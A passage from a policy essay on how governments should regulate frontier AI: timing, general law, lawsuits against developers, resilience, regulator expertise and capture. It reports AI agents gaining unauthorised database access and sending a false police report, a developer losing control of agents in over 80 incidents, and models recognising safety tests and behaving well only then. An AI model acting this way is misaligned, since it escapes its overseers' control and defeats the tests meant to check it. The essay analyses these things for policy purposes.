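The 39 months match the time the EU spent on the AI Act. If lawmakers could respond in one year, the loss from waiting in the second case would fall from 10.9 to 7.5, and waiting for more evidence would be the better choice. The same is true for any response time under about 32 months. Slow lawmaking is therefore a reason to act early even when every harm is repairable.

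The case for waiting is stronger when early rules may miss their target. If an early rule works only half the time, acting early is worthwhile only when L is above about 67. If lawmakers also have to spend 5 to repeal a rule that failed, L has to be above about 83.

If the irreversible loss is 500, acting is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 2%, or above 4% if the rule works half the time. But as the possible loss grows, the required probability shrinks towards zero, and the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction against almost any imagined disaster. People who argue this way need some evidence that the danger is real and that their rule would reduce it. They also have to count the irreversible losses that rules can cause, such as the deaths of patients whom a new medicine would have saved if a rule had not delayed it.

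Lawmakers can also prepare to regulate later without adopting a full rule now. Suppose there is a 30% chance of needing a later fix that costs 40, and spending 2 now on inspectors and legal powers would reduce that cost to 20. Preparing then costs 8 on average (2 plus 30% of 20), compared with 10 for acting now and 12 for simply waiting.

Collingridge would object that nobody knows whether the 30% figure is right. That is a fair objection to using such numbers to set policy, but they are still useful for working out what people disagree about, because two people who agree about the chance of harm may disagree about whether anyone could repair it.

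### The case for acting early

People who want early rules usually think that some mistakes with AI would be impossible to repair. Publishing a model's weights is one, and losing control of a system that can resist correction might be another. Even a less dramatic failure could be very hard to reverse if hospitals, banks and armies depended on the system that failed.

*Radical Optionality* makes a moderate case that relies more on uncertainty about AI than on a prediction of disaster. It assumes a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It also assumes that nobody yet knows what the risks and benefits will be, and that governments will have to oversee such a technology to some degree. If so, governments should build expertise and institutions early so that they have more choices later. A government that waits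 for the uncertainty to clear may have no competent staff when it needs them. Building this capacity early resembles the option of spending 2 on inspectors, and it is much easier to defend than an early ban.

Lawmakers who act early face a dilemma of control over their own rules, because laws can become entrenched too. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call technology-specific statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and the people who handle compliance acquire an interest in keeping them. They point to California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture. Manufacturers followed it across the United States, adding flame retardants that turned out to be potentially toxic. California took almost four decades to replace the test that had encouraged those chemicals.

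The example is a strong argument against early rules that dictate a technical solution. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report accidents, which a legislature could drop without anyone having to redesign a product. Repealing a bad statute may also take decades of effort, but it is possible, unlike recalling a published model.

### The case for relying on general law

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is the fullest case for waiting. Dickinson argues that new technologies tend to inspire wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation, and finds this pattern in the reaction to inventions from the printing press to video games. On this view, lawmakers can't gather the scattered and changing information they would need to write good detailed rules, the largest companies influence the rules that result, and agencies often leave those rules alone because revising them is so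 burdensome.

Dickinson gives the example of Mississippi's law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. A law meant to regulate the industry may therefore protect its leading companies.

Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as the rules against fraud and negligence, most of which judges developed over centuries. Dickinson and Frazier explain how that law could handle AI. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, a court can ask whether the company is to blame for spreading a damaging falsehood, even if no person wrote the sentence. If a robot injures someone, the court can ask whether its design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the operator was careless. When a machine is too complex for the victim to show exactly what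 went wrong, courts can use a long-standing rule that lets them infer negligence from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it.

Lawsuits also uncover facts that legislators wouldn't have known to ask about, and judges can adapt a standard such as "reasonable care" without a new law.

General law is less effective at preventing very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth 1,000 takes a 1% risk of causing harm worth 50,000. The expected harm is 500, but the company can lose at most 1,000, so its own expected loss is only 10. It would refuse to spend 20 on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the expected benefit to society is 25 times the cost.

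Dickinson and Frazier mention insurance as a way to smooth losses. However, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Dickinson and Frazier do accept that truly new, systemic risks may need targeted and temporary statutes. This is a large concession, because such risks are the main reason people want to regulate frontier AI.

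### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

General law can sometimes prevent harm, because a judge can issue an injunction before the harm happens. Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court for an injunction on 12 November 2026. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal concept covering interference with rights a whole community shares.

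The plaintiffs object to five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

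The California nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want a separate order to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

The plaintiffs rely on recent incidents and the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners allege, for example, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly".

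Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023.

The order they want would be harder to obtain and to apply. A judge would need a way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another, and the leading developers disagree about how to measure that. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, leaving Chinese developers free to continue. A judge might reasonably conclude that a decision this large belongs to a legislature. No court had ruled on the case by the day after the filing.

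Four days later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used the same statute in a more conventional way, to sue OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. A court is much better equipped to judge these claims because they concern a particular event and particular statements.

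California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the argument that litigation uncovers facts. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, so the full number may be higher.

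The penalties may be too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI's two legal entities would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change its practices could cost the company more than either the penalties or the lost profits.

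An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge facing every major AI lab (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order against one company doesn't bind its rivals, which is a weakness of regulating through lawsuits, though it doesn't excuse what OpenAI did.

Courts can also be very slow. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000, 22 years after the United States banned lead paint in homes in 1978. The suit, which relied partly on a public nuisance theory, settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts can rule faster on a request for an early order, but they don't always. Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's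 *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. The lawsuit probably contributed little to that decision, because Sam Altman attributed the pause to the July break-in.

AI companies may face opposite demands. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Other plaintiffs are suing these companies for refusing to stop. Each court will decide only the case before it, and neither is responsible for setting the right pace for the industry.

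### Old laws and regulatory debt

Programmers take on "technical debt" when they use shortcuts to finish a product on time, which makes every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that governments take on a similar "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

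Their clearest example is the use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. These controls are meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals, so they provide no general standard for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, and other developers learned little about how to avoid one. Officials acted more quickly than Congress probably could have, but they set no rule for later cases.

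The charge is less convincing against the laws that Dickinson defends. Fraud law applies across industries, and a court that punished OpenAI for misleading its customers would be using it as intended. The nonprofits' suit is more vulnerable to the charge. If a judge decided that developing a more capable model was a public nuisance, later judges would have to decide whether the same reasoning covered a virus laboratory or a chip factory. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the sale of opioids, partly because it saw no clear limit to the theory.

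Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection. They doubt that an industry body could do the job by itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces federal securities laws under a government agency's supervision, and an AI version without such laws to enforce would have much less authority.

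New statutes can also develop problems that need fixing, as when the EU had to amend the AI Act before some of its main rules applied. And Congress has not passed the comprehensive law that Ramzanali and Lenhart want, although that may change now that the Democrats have won control. Until it passes one, the practical alternative to stretching an old statute will often be to do nothing.

### The case for resilience

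Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prepare for harm from AI more than they try to keep the technology out of people's hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They recommend resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and they sort the measures into four groups:

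- strengthening society in general, for instance by protecting a free press
- building the knowledge that good policy needs, through research, transparency and technical expertise in government
- improving defences directly, with early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, by promoting competition and allowing companies to publish models' weights

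The first three groups make sense under almost any view of AI's future, which is a big advantage given how much people disagree about it. They also suit Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct, because a government can expand, redirect or cancel a reporting system as it learns more. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so someone can accept it and still want new rules for those.

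Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. Knowledge of how to build it is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so the restrictions would have to become harsher over time. If the restrictions failed, people who had relied on them would have few other defences.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, refines this argument. AI may transform workplaces slowly because organisations take time to change, but attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The danger of misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Software that automatically finds flaws in other software has been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of it. To protect against biological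 attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more effectively, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restricting access to a dangerous ability delays its spread by a few months at most, because published models are not far behind the best private ones. They conclude that preparation is more urgent than restriction. But that time can be valuable if defenders use it well. Restriction made preparation possible when Anthropic withheld Mythos and used it for defence.

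The July 2026 break-in is mixed evidence. The models were unreleased, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. Laboratories still need supervision even if customers have better defences. On the other hand, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The intruders reached five customer datasets, and the damage might have been much worse at a company less able to investigate.

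*AI is not normal technology* objects to the reasoning behind the comparison with electricity. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but this doesn't show that they will stay gradual or that AI resembles earlier inventions in other ways. If AI differs from them, resilience may fail in the worst cases, because a society can recover from a shock only if it survives with its institutions intact.

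Governments may also fail to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. A president can restrict a few companies far more easily. Resilience may be the better policy and still be a poor reason to oppose restrictions if nobody funds it.

Spreading AI widely is the least cautious part of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme. They admit that publishing models' weights might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed carefully and be ready to change course. A government can change course on models that companies haven't yet published, but it can do almost nothing about the copies people already have.

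## Do regulators understand the systems they govern?

A government that wants to restrict AI, or prepare for the damage it might do, needs people who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Critics often complain that regulators don't understand AI. They may mean that legislators are unfamiliar with the technology, that agencies lack the staff, money or legal access to examine it, or that some facts about AI models are unknown even to the companies that build them.

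| Who doesn't know | Example | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislators | A committee chair has never tried a chatbot | Technical advisers who work for the legislature |
| Agencies | A testing centre can't hire specialists or see unreleased models | Money, higher pay, duties on companies to disclose |
| Everyone | Nobody can say how a model will behave outside a test | Research, and rules that allow for not knowing |

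Teaching senators about AI will not give an agency access to an unreleased model, and a larger agency budget will not help if the developer cannot explain the model either.

### Legislators who don't use AI

More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they never or rarely used AI, according to *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, September 2026). Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that allocates federal spending, said she needed a "primer on AI". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI.

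The interviews can't show how common inexperience with AI is among politicians. Those interviewed make up about 5% of Congress and the governors and aren't a random sample, and a senator who has never tried AI makes a better story than one who uses it every day. Age doesn't fully explain the inexperience. Senator John Hickenlooper, who is 74, said he used AI for everything, and Representative Don Beyer, 76, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

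Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had never used AI as far as he knew. He said through a spokesperson that people "don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated". He is right that legislators don't need to have used what they regulate, but they do need knowledge of it, which they can get from others. Those who regulate heroin can draw on more than a century of work by doctors and chemists.

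Using a chatbot also teaches people little about the worst dangers, because someone who asks for help with an email won't discover whether the same model can hack a bank. Regular users do at least notice how quickly the systems improve. One Republican senator, speaking anonymously, told Axios that colleagues' lack of experience had contributed to a knee-jerk hostility to AI.

Whether Pallone's reply is good enough depends on what the legislature is deciding.

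| Decision | What it mainly requires |
| --- | --- |
| May people make sexual images of others without their consent? | A moral judgement |
| What yearly chance of a catastrophe may a company impose on the public? | A judgement about acceptable risk |
| Who pays when an AI agent damages a stranger's computer? | A judgement about fairness, and some economics |
| May a company publish a model's weights? | A judgement about risk, and the knowledge that nobody can recall them |
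| Which models should a safety rule cover? | Technical knowledge |
| Which test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon? | Technical knowledge, some of which nobody has yet |

The EU prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that required no understanding of neural networks. Setting a compute threshold took technical knowledge, but the threshold still became less effective within a year, so expertise about current systems doesn't guarantee a rule that fits later ones.

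A legislature can decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the measuring to an agency, but the two tasks are hard to separate. Suppose officials have to decide how often a safety test may block a harmless model by mistake. A test with fewer false alarms usually misses more real dangers, so officials who set this statistical threshold are also weighing companies' losses against the public's safety. A legislator who can't follow the technical details may not notice that someone else has made this choice.

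### When Congress had its own experts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it advice independent of the White House and lobbyists. A board of six Republicans and six Democrats, drawn equally from the House and Senate, oversaw it. By the 1990s the office had a staff of roughly 140 and cost a little over $20 million a year. Its analysts consulted outside experts and people with a stake in the question, then described several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one. They produced about 750 reports.

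Some of these reports probably influenced legislation. In 1983 the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme resented the office for doubting, in other reports, that a near-perfect shield was possible.

A new Republican majority abolished Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a promise to cut Congress's own spending. Members had also complained that a full study could take well over a year, often longer than the debate it was meant to inform. AI would make that problem worse, because at the recent pace of progress, the longest tasks AI systems can complete would become more than 20 times longer during an 18-month study. A similar office could still explain matters that change slowly, such as how companies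 train models or what an inspector can learn from a data centre, but it would need a quicker kind of report for anything else. GAO, Congress's audit office, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work.

The office's bipartisan board didn't protect it, because a majority in Congress could close it by refusing to fund it. Its work also gave legislators access only to the private information that companies chose to share.

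### What governments spend on examining AI

The US government tests frontier models at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Congress gave it $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the 2026 figure at $11 million and show a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP, a think tank, counts about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a federal loan.

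Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had over 140 staff in 2026. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that more than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 people that July in the unit that evaluates models, so the safety unit may have shrunk.

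The table compares these bodies with three older American regulators. The drug figure comes from *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), and the nuclear and aviation figures are approximate budgets from the mid-2020s.

| Body | Resources | Power over a product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | $10–15 million a year | Tests models if the developer agrees |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Tests models if the developer agrees |
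| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff | Can demand documents and access, fine a developer and order a model off the market |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Over $900 million a year | Licenses every commercial reactor |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety branch | Over $1.5 billion a year | Certifies every aircraft design |
| Food and Drug Administration, drugs | $2.1 billion a year | Approves new drugs before sale |

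The totals exaggerate the difference, because the drug regulator oversees thousands of products while only a few companies build frontier models. The nuclear industry is a fairer comparison because it is also small. The United States has about 94 working power reactors, and its nuclear regulator has roughly $10 million for each, or somewhat less after paying for its other duties. CAISI has about $10 million for all of frontier AI.

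Estimates of what CAISI needs are several times higher than its budget. IFP thinks basic tests and standards would take $26 million, and all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre would take at least $84 million. IFP was campaigning for a larger budget, but its estimate isn't extravagant. It assumes a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million pays for 28 specialists and leaves nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make the centre permanent, thinks it will need close to $100 million. His bill provides $20 million. He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure.

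### Hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere

Even regulators with enough money can struggle to hire specialists, because government rules limit what they can pay and whom they can hire. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025. The EU's AI Office advertised jobs paying $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

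The AI Office recruits only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. It takes months to choose candidates, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, on 31 July 2026, two days before the office gained its power to fine developers.

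Britain shows that different pay and hiring rules help a government recruit technical staff. Its institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. By August 2025, less than two years after it opened, it employed about 250 people, around 90 of them technical. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

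The US Congress has made similar exceptions, freeing bank regulators from the ordinary pay scale in 1989 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002, partly because they kept losing staff to the firms they supervised. But a government that doubled its AI salaries would still pay far less than a frontier developer, so it has to attract people who want to do public work or who will come for a few years. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress he wanted such "tours of duty".

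The two AI Office units that supervise general-purpose models had 71 people in August 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200.

### What voluntary testing lets a government see

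Under a voluntary agreement, a developer lets government testers use a model, often shortly before release. The testers give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a dangerous experiment, and check what it produces. Sometimes the developer switches off safeguards so the testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

This testing has been useful. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister saying that the country's institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. In March, Narayan told Parliament that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers have good reason to cooperate, because they get expert testing from people who may know things about weapons that a company isn't allowed to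 know.

But the developer decides which models the testers see and for how long. Testers may learn little about earlier versions, systems that only the company's staff use, or accidents during training. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from "a company blog post". Access can also be uneven within a government. According to IFP, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure still couldn't use Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

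When a company can choose which test results to show a regulator, good evidence can become nearly worthless. Suppose the company runs four independent tests, each with a 20% chance of revealing a real danger. A regulator who sees all four results has a 59% chance of learning about the danger. If the company shows only the most reassuring result, the regulator learns about the danger only when all four tests reveal it, which happens about once in 600 cases.

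Testers who find a danger may have no power to act on it. Hansard records the MP Anneliese Dodds pointing out in the House of Commons that the institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal. Dodds's point is a fair criticism of relying on voluntary tests, but it doesn't show that the institute was ignorant. A test for help with biological weapons won't reveal what a model does with photographs, and the institute couldn't have blocked the release.

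Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. This fixes the problem of selective access in Europe, at least on paper. The office still needs people who know what to ask for and can interpret the answers, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. For now, the EU has more legal power than expertise, while Britain has the opposite problem.

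The public learns even less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The article reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research on how safely models perform. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) shows that a senator was already asking in June about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop. The centre still publishes some work on methods. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft advice about measuring how much AI increases what people can do. Publishing methods helps other testers, but buyers and legislators also need to know how particular models performed.

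### What the developers don't know either

Nobody can reliably work out from a model's billions of weights why it gave a particular answer or what it will do in a new situation, even though its developer can read all of them. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside models, but not nearly enough to certify one as safe.

A regulator can't come to understand an AI system by demanding an explanation from the company that built it, because the company doesn't have one. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A law could require companies to disclose that uncertainty, as Anthropic already has, but disclosure wouldn't reduce it.

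Regulators have dealt with unexplained products before. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how they worked. Drug regulators mostly ask whether a drug works and what harm it does, which they assess through tests on patients. This method assumes the drug will have the same effects after approval as in the trial. That assumption is less safe for AI models, which often recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so similar trials provide weaker evidence.

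A regulator learns less from a safety test if dangerous models can recognise it and behave well. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches nine out of ten dangerous models without ever failing a harmless one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the chance rises to almost 6%. If all of them do, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test, and the regulator has learned nothing. Hiring more people to run the same test wouldn't help, because the models would recognise it each time.

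Research is the best remedy for shared ignorance, and the British institute funds some through more than £15 million in grants. Until that research succeeds, regulators can write rules that allow for what nobody knows. They might limit what a model can access, require companies to release it to a few users first, or require safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible case. Companies have sometimes taken such precautions themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

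A law can also make developers prove that their models are safe, as drug companies must. Kornbluh supports this and cites a bill by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs under which testers assigned by the government would check models before release or wide use inside the company. But it is hard to decide what counts as proof. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a strict standard would block every model, and a lenient one would approve models without establishing that they are safe. The legislature has to decide how much unexplained risk to accept in return for the benefits, and Pallone's reply is largely correct about that choice.

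### How dependence turns into capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery when an agency relies on companies for knowledge it lacks. The companies have most of that knowledge, so they explain the technology, supply the data and suggest how to measure the risk. Officials who hear mainly from companies start to see the problem as companies do. If access is voluntary, officials also have a reason not to offend a developer that could withdraw it.

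Aviation shows how a regulator's dependence on industry can fail, even at a large and experienced agency. American law lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying their companies' designs, because the government doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down, and misled officials at the Federal Aviation Administration about how powerful it had become. In 2018 and 2019 the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The agency had far more money and legal power than any AI regulator has today, but it lacked independent knowledge of this crucial software.

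AI regulators depend on the industry for tools and people as well as information. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemical risks that Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers, built to help government agencies judge models. The British institute's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team. These connections don't prove capture, and they also make the institute good at its job, because a government that hired no one from the industry would have very inexperienced staff.

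CAISSI's stated purpose is a clearer cause for concern. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and charges it with resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISSI may therefore find it awkward to announce that an American model is dangerous, even if every tester is honest.

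Research on AI lobbying is still thin. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted about 450 organisations lobbying the US government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. The count includes universities and charities as well as companies, and it doesn't measure how much influence they had. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry shapes American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described influence over academic research, and nine said companies control what information reaches policymakers. The interviews are good evidence of the methods companies use, but they can't show how often those methods work.

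In 2022 OpenAI told European officials in writing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, according to documents obtained by *Time*. The final AI Act doesn't treat such models as high-risk by themselves. OpenAI may have influenced this, but France, Germany and Italy also wanted lighter rules, partly to help European companies. OpenAI's argument may also have been right. Accepting a correct argument from a company isn't regulatory capture, but officials can't tell which arguments are correct without independent expertise.

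Funding an agency through compulsory fees can make it less dependent on a legislature that the industry lobbies. American nuclear operators pay nearly all of their regulator's budget, and drug companies pay about two-thirds of the cost of regulating drugs. After drug fees began in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration hired more reviewers and approved drugs much faster. Critics worry that it now treats companies as customers, particularly because it renegotiates the fees with them every five years. Congress could reduce that risk for an AI regulator by setting the fees in law and giving companies no say in how the regulator spends them.

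An agency can be independent of the industry but not of politicians. According to ABC News, CAISSI's staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned a few months later. Closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and attention, but they might also lead it to soften findings that embarrass him or companies he favours.

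### Scientific panels and duties to disclose

A panel of outside scientists can give governments a second opinion at little cost. More than 100 experts contributed to the safety report that Bengio chairs, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. AI companies commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments that disagree about policy accept its account of the science. It relies mostly on published research, so it can't replace an inspector.

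The EU has given its panel a more active role. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a body of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and national authorities. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, so a warning doesn't have to start with an official or a company. The panel first met in the summer of 2026, about a year after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, so it has hardly any record yet.

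Neither panels nor agencies can assess what companies keep to themselves. Requiring companies to disclose test results, safety plans and serious incidents costs a government much less than finding the same facts itself. The requirement needs a penalty, since California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its incidents. Officials also need a way to learn what a company has left out. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for developers' employees to report violations, and if an incident never left the company's own computers, an employee may be the only person able to report it.

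## Can law be designed to keep pace?

A warning from a scientist or an employee is useful only if somebody can change the rules in response. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits within months by a two-thirds vote, and legislatures have also found ways to keep domestic rules current. These methods usually make the law less certain or less democratic, and some leave more room for regulatory capture.

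### Broad duties instead of detailed rules

Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates can freeze early assumptions into law. A legislature can avoid this by stating the result it wants and leaving companies to work out how to achieve it. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Each employer assesses the dangers of its own workplace and takes precautions. Inspectors can order improvements or stop dangerous work, and an employer facing prosecution must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The same wording now covers technology that Parliament had not seen in 1974, such as warehouse robots.

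Courts can raise such a standard as technology improves. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court thought the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them. The owners could not have been sure that the law required a radio until the ruling, which came four years after the storm.

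In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would impose a broad duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California's SB 53 is milder. It lets developers design their own safety practices, but they must disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims. The title of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) summarizes this approach.

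A duty of care would be less certain for AI than for tugboats, because AI has no accepted safety measure comparable to a tugboat's radio. Judges would have to decide what a reasonable developer does, even though developers disagree about this.

### Letting an agency change the numbers

A legislature can also write a detailed rule and let officials update parts of it. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over the compute threshold for systemic risk, through a procedure called a delegated act:

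1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the member governments.
3. Either body can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by three more.
4. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

The Commission can also decide that an individual model below the threshold carries systemic risk, without changing the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel, and it considers factors such as the model's test results and number of users.

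The EU has used delegated acts in other fields for years. In March 2015, the Commission used one to add four plastic softeners to the list of substances restricted in electrical goods. The law changed quickly, but manufacturers of most products had until July 2019 to bring their goods into compliance.

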